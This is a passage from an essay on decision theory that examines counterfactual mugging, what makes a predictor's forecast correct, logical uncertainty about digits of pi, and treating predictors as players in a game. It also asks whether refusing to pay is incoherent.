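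Another objection is that the agent might respond differently to heads and tails, so its payment after one wouldn't show what it would do after the other. Chris_Leong granted that this needed an answer and suggested that an agent may understand itself well enough to know it will respond the same way to both, even before it knows what that response will be. The coin's result is irrelevant here, so most agents probably would respond the same way. An agent that had decided to pay only after heads could not use the evidentialist's calculation.

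### What does the forecast have to match?

Omega is supposed to predict perfectly what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Demski has asked whether there is a fact that would make such a prediction correct. Nobody will ever see the agent respond to the other result, so no later event can show the prediction to be wrong. A nonrealist like Taylor would say that in some cases there is no such fact, and then it is unclear what "perfect" means.

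Predicting what will happen is different from judging what would have happened if you had acted otherwise. In the blog post *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals*, a time traveller offers you a game in which you may toss a fair coin, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails. He has seen today's results and tells you that every fair coin tossed today lands tails. If you toss, you will lose $1, so it seems you shouldn't. But if you decide not to toss, he has told you nothing about how your coin *would* have landed, because he saw only the actual future. His report is then consistent with the toss having had an expected value of 50 cents.

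This time traveller could run Newcomb's problem, because he would need to know only what the agent will do. He couldn't run counterfactual mugging when the coin lands heads, because he would need a model of the agent that he could apply to a situation that never happened.

If the agent is a program, Omega can run its code with "tails" as the input and read the output. That run is an actual event, and what the code returns for a given input is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on any other world. What a person would have done is less well defined. It may depend on how Omega would have phrased the request or on the mood the person would have been in, and a description of the game specifies neither, so there may be no single right answer for Omega to find.

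The agent's money depends on the forecast, not on whether the forecast is true. In the prisoner's dilemma version, an evidentialist needs to know how often people who paid went home with $9,900, which an observer could find out by counting. Even the forecasts can be tested to some extent. Suppose Omega writes down what the agent would do after each result before it tosses the coin. The toss then determines at random which forecast is tested, and if the tested forecasts are nearly always right, it is reasonable to rely on the method that produced the others. A realist will add that the untested forecasts are probably true as well, but someone who takes the device view can give the same advice without that claim.

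### A coin that could not have landed otherwise

Omega can use arithmetic instead of a coin. It picks a distant digit of pi that neither it nor the agent has worked out. If the digit is odd, it will ask for $1,000. If the digit is even, it will give the agent $1,000,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid if the digit had been odd. The agent gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, so the policy of paying is worth

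0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

The digit turns out to be odd. Now there is no possible world where it is even, and no quantum branch either, so even a modal realist can't say that a counterpart got the million because this digit was even. (A determined one might ask how Omega picked the digit. If it did so at random, there may be worlds where it picked a different digit, and that one was even.)

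The device view handles the early calculation easily. Before anyone works out the digit, the 0.5 expresses ordinary ignorance, and a table with a column for each possibility represents it sensibly. The view has trouble once the digit is known, because an updateless agent must keep using a column that it knows contradicts mathematics. It's also unclear how much mathematics the agent should have known to begin with. An agent that could work out the digit instantly was never ignorant of it and would refuse to pay, while a slower one would pay. If the agent is to reason as if it hadn't done this calculation, we need to know which other calculations it should ignore. Presumably it may keep 2 + 2 = 4.

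This problem is one reason for Dai's later doubts. Thirteen years after cousin_it listed five open problems for theories of this kind, Dai commented that he thought at least four were still open. In one of them, an agent plays Newcomb's problem against a predictor with much less computing power. The predictor works out that the agent will simulate it, learn its forecast, treat the forecast as fixed and take both boxes. So the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000. Dai says the obvious remedy is to be updateless about logical facts too, but that nobody knows how to do this without causing other problems.

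Dai has also doubted whether updateless choice gets counterfactual mugging right, because it seems incompatible with selfishness. If someone copies an updateless agent, both copies keep the original's ranking of outcomes, so the second cares about the first just as much as the first cares about itself. Copies of a selfish human would each care more about themselves. Dai thinks this sort of selfishness is closely related to the intuition that one should refuse to pay. He doesn't know whether such selfishness is a mistake, or how to build it into the theory if it isn't.

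One can build in something like it by changing the utilities. Let the agent count every outcome after heads as worth the same constant amount, c, because it will turn out not to live in that world. Then:

- paying: 0.5c − 0.5 × $100 = 0.5c − $50
- refusing: 0.5c

The updateless formula now recommends refusing, even though the weights are still 0.5. So updateless choice supports paying only if we also assume that the agent still wants the $10,000 in a world it has learned isn't its own. A defender of updateless choice objected that this device doesn't always reproduce conditioning. When an agent's choice determines whether it exists, the arbitrary number c can change the recommendation.

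### Predictors as players

Perhaps the verdict seems strange only because we think of Omega as part of the environment. A recent proposal is to treat such a predictor as another player in a game, who chooses its move based on what it expects the agent to do.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. If the proposer knows that the second player would reject anything under $4, he offers $4, so the second player's policy earns $4 without her having to reject anything. If the proposer misjudges her and offers $1, the policy requires her to give up that dollar. Similarly, criminals who can tell which companies never pay ransoms will leave those companies alone, but they will occasionally make a mistake, and a company that never pays will lose its data.

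On this proposal, a mugging victim who has seen tails is in the bad branch of a good policy. Critics judge the branch while defenders judge the policy, and the meaning of "rational" doesn't settle which of them is right. The comparison suits the device view, because a game tree has branches that play never reaches, and game theorists don't ask whether those branches exist.

The comparison with game theory makes the verdict more familiar, but it doesn't clearly support paying. By backward induction, the agent will refuse to pay after tails, so Omega should expect that and pay nothing after heads. Most game theorists would say that a threat to reject $1 in the ultimatum game is not credible for the same reason. The agent can escape this reasoning if Omega reads its policy directly, since adopting the policy then works like an earlier move that Omega can see. But that is a reason to have adopted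 the policy, and an agent who has seen tails still has to decide whether to follow it.

Being easy to predict isn't always an advantage either. In another problem on cousin_it's list, two players each write down a sum of money, and both get nothing if the total is more than $10. A human playing against a superintelligence can write $9, knowing that the superintelligence will foresee this and settle for $1.

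### Is refusing incoherent?

Before the toss, a refuser would rather be an agent that pays, but after tails it would rather not pay. This change in preference costs it money if it hears about the game in advance. Suppose it can buy a contract for $1,000 that will force it to pay. With the contract, it ends up with $9,000 after heads and −$1,100 after tails, an average of $3,950, so it should buy. An agent that would pay anyway doesn't need the contract, so it ends up $1,000 better off on either result.

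That is expensive, but it's not a sure loss, since the refuser comes out ahead if the coin lands heads. It becomes a sure loss if someone offers, after tails, to let the refuser cancel the contract for $50. The refuser accepts, because it would otherwise have to pay $100. But an accurate Omega would have foreseen this and paid nothing after heads, so the refuser loses $1,000 after heads and $1,050 after tails. A refuser that thinks ahead can avoid this loss. If it knows that it would cancel, it knows the contract is worthless and won't buy it.

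So in Nesov's puzzle, refusing fails only the test about abandoned plans, which causal theorists already accept failing. An agent that first hears of the game after the toss has no plan to abandon. Before the toss, a policy of refusing is worth $4,950 less on average than a policy of paying, but refusing is not incoherent once the coin has landed tails.

Refusing is harder to defend in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Whichever way the coin lands, a refuser ends up with nothing and an agent that always pays ends up with $9,900. A causal theorist can again say that Omega rewards irrational people, and that given Omega's forecast, each refusal saved $100. An evidentialist doesn't need this defence, and can refuse to pay $100 in the first game and pay it in the second without giving any weight to an outcome that didn't happen.
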